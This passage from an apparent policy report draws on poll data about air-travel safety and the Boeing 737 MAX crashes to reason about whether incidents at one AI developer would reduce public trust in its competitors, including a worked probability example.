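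In a poll that month, 71% of Americans called flying somewhat or very safe, according to Mahoning Matters (2025). That share fell to 64% in February 2025, shortly after a collision near Washington killed 67 people. Confidence in federal agencies to keep flying safe also fell between the two polls, from 62% to 55%, according to AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025). The drop in confidence came from Democrats, who had just lost the presidency, so the crash was probably not the only cause.

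People do not seem to fly because they trust institutions. AP-NORC (2024) found that only about 20% of adults had a great deal of confidence in federal agencies, airlines or aircraft manufacturers to keep flying safe, compared with about 40% for pilots. Frequent flyers were especially likely to think flying was safe. Repeated safe landings may have reassured them, although people who are afraid of flying also fly less. Using a chatbot gives people similar reassurance about its everyday answers, but not about what a developer's most powerful models are doing inside the company.

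### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a harder test because the usual checks failed. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Fortune (2020) reports that an international review found American regulators had been ill-prepared to assess Boeing's design changes. MPR News' *737 Max scandal cuts Boeing's once rock-solid image* (2019) reports that Boeing officials had known of flaws before the crashes and appeared to have played down safety concerns. Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for American Airlines' pilots, said their attitude had gone beyond "trust but verify" to "show me".

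The public took less notice than the pilots did. Global News' *Low ticket prices more important than make of plane* (2019) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2019 in which only about half of American adults said they were familiar with the crashes. Half thought airlines put profit before passenger safety, almost the same share as in April 2018, before either crash. Asked what mattered most when they bought a ticket, 57% said the price and only 3% said the maker or model of the plane.

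The Boeing 737 MAX returned to American service in December 2020 after being grounded for twenty months. Ipsos (2020) found that 26% of people were likely to fly in one immediately, and 37% once it had been flying for at least six months. Skift reports that only 39% were familiar with the crashes by the time of the poll, but 57% said they were unlikely to fly in the plane after the pollster told them about its safety problems. INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020) had predicted that the planes would fly full despite such answers, and the MAX did become a common sight again. Passengers mostly choose flights by price and time, and many never learn what type of plane they will be on.

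Some people had better reasons to fly in the plane. A former airline executive, who trusted the inspections rather than Boeing, told Fortune that he would have had qualms about the plane before the grounding, but that it was now probably safer than most because several regulators had examined it.

Boeing's reputation recovered slowly and then fell again. Morning Consult's *Boeing 737 Max 9 Blowout Blemishes Consumer Trust in the Air Giant* reports that the company had been regaining trust when a panel blew off a 737 Max 9 in January 2024. Among Americans who knew the brand, net trust fell from 32 points in December 2023 to 20 in January. Among all adults, it fell from 25 points to 9 by February, according to Morning Consult's *Trust in Boeing Continues to Dip, but It's Not Impacting Airlines* (2024). Nobody died in the accident, but people may have seen it as proof that Boeing had not changed.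 In 2025, the company's reputation score was still 13 points lower than in 2019, according to Axios' *Culture wars and scandals drag down corporate reputations* (2025).

The public continued to accept flying after a scandal that did lasting damage to trust in the manufacturer. Independent investigation may have helped, but flying had also been very safe for decades, and passengers had few other ways to cross a continent in a day. AI differs from aviation in all these respects. With only four older cases and at least six differences between them, we cannot tell from history which difference matters most.

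### Whether one company's incident hurts its rivals

The MAX is also relevant to how an incident at one company affects trust in others. This matters more for AI, where several developers compete, than for a single nuclear operator or food ministry. An incident at one AI developer could lower trust in all of them, as one doctor's error lowered trust in doctors in Eiser and White's experiment. They suggested that the error cast doubt on the system that had put the doctor in his role.

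Boeing's troubles did not spread in this way. Americans' trust in its main rival, Airbus, kept rising from the middle of 2019, though unevenly. Net trust in airlines was 18 points in February 2024, three points higher than a year earlier. Axios' *Boeing isn't grounding airline reputations* (2024) reports that Alaska Airlines entered the Axios ranking of the hundred most visible companies that year at number 50, after the airline's chief executive publicly demanded better work from Boeing. Airlines were Boeing's customers, so people could see them as victims. Morning Consult maintains that one airline's scandal often hurts the others, but its example is the travel disruption of 2022 and 2023, which affected many airlines directly.

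The difference may depend on whether people think the companies share the fault. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody can reliably control current AI models. She puts each developer's yearly risk of a serious break-in at 40% if that is true and 10% if it isn't, which gives an overall risk of 19%. If one developer then reports a break-in, her estimate of the chance that the models are uncontrollable rises to 63%, and her estimate of each competitor's risk rises to 29%. But if an investigation shows that the developer had left out a safeguard its competitors all use, she has no reason to think worse of them.

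After OpenAI and then Anthropic reported break-ins in the summer of 2026, it became easier to believe that AI developers shared a fault. No published poll shows whether trust in their competitors fell as a result. In the year before the reports, trust in different AI brands had moved separately, with Gemini gaining 6 points of net trust in the United States while xAI lost 5.5.

If distrust does spread, a developer's reputation depends partly on companies it does not control, so it has a reason to want them inspected. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against them all.
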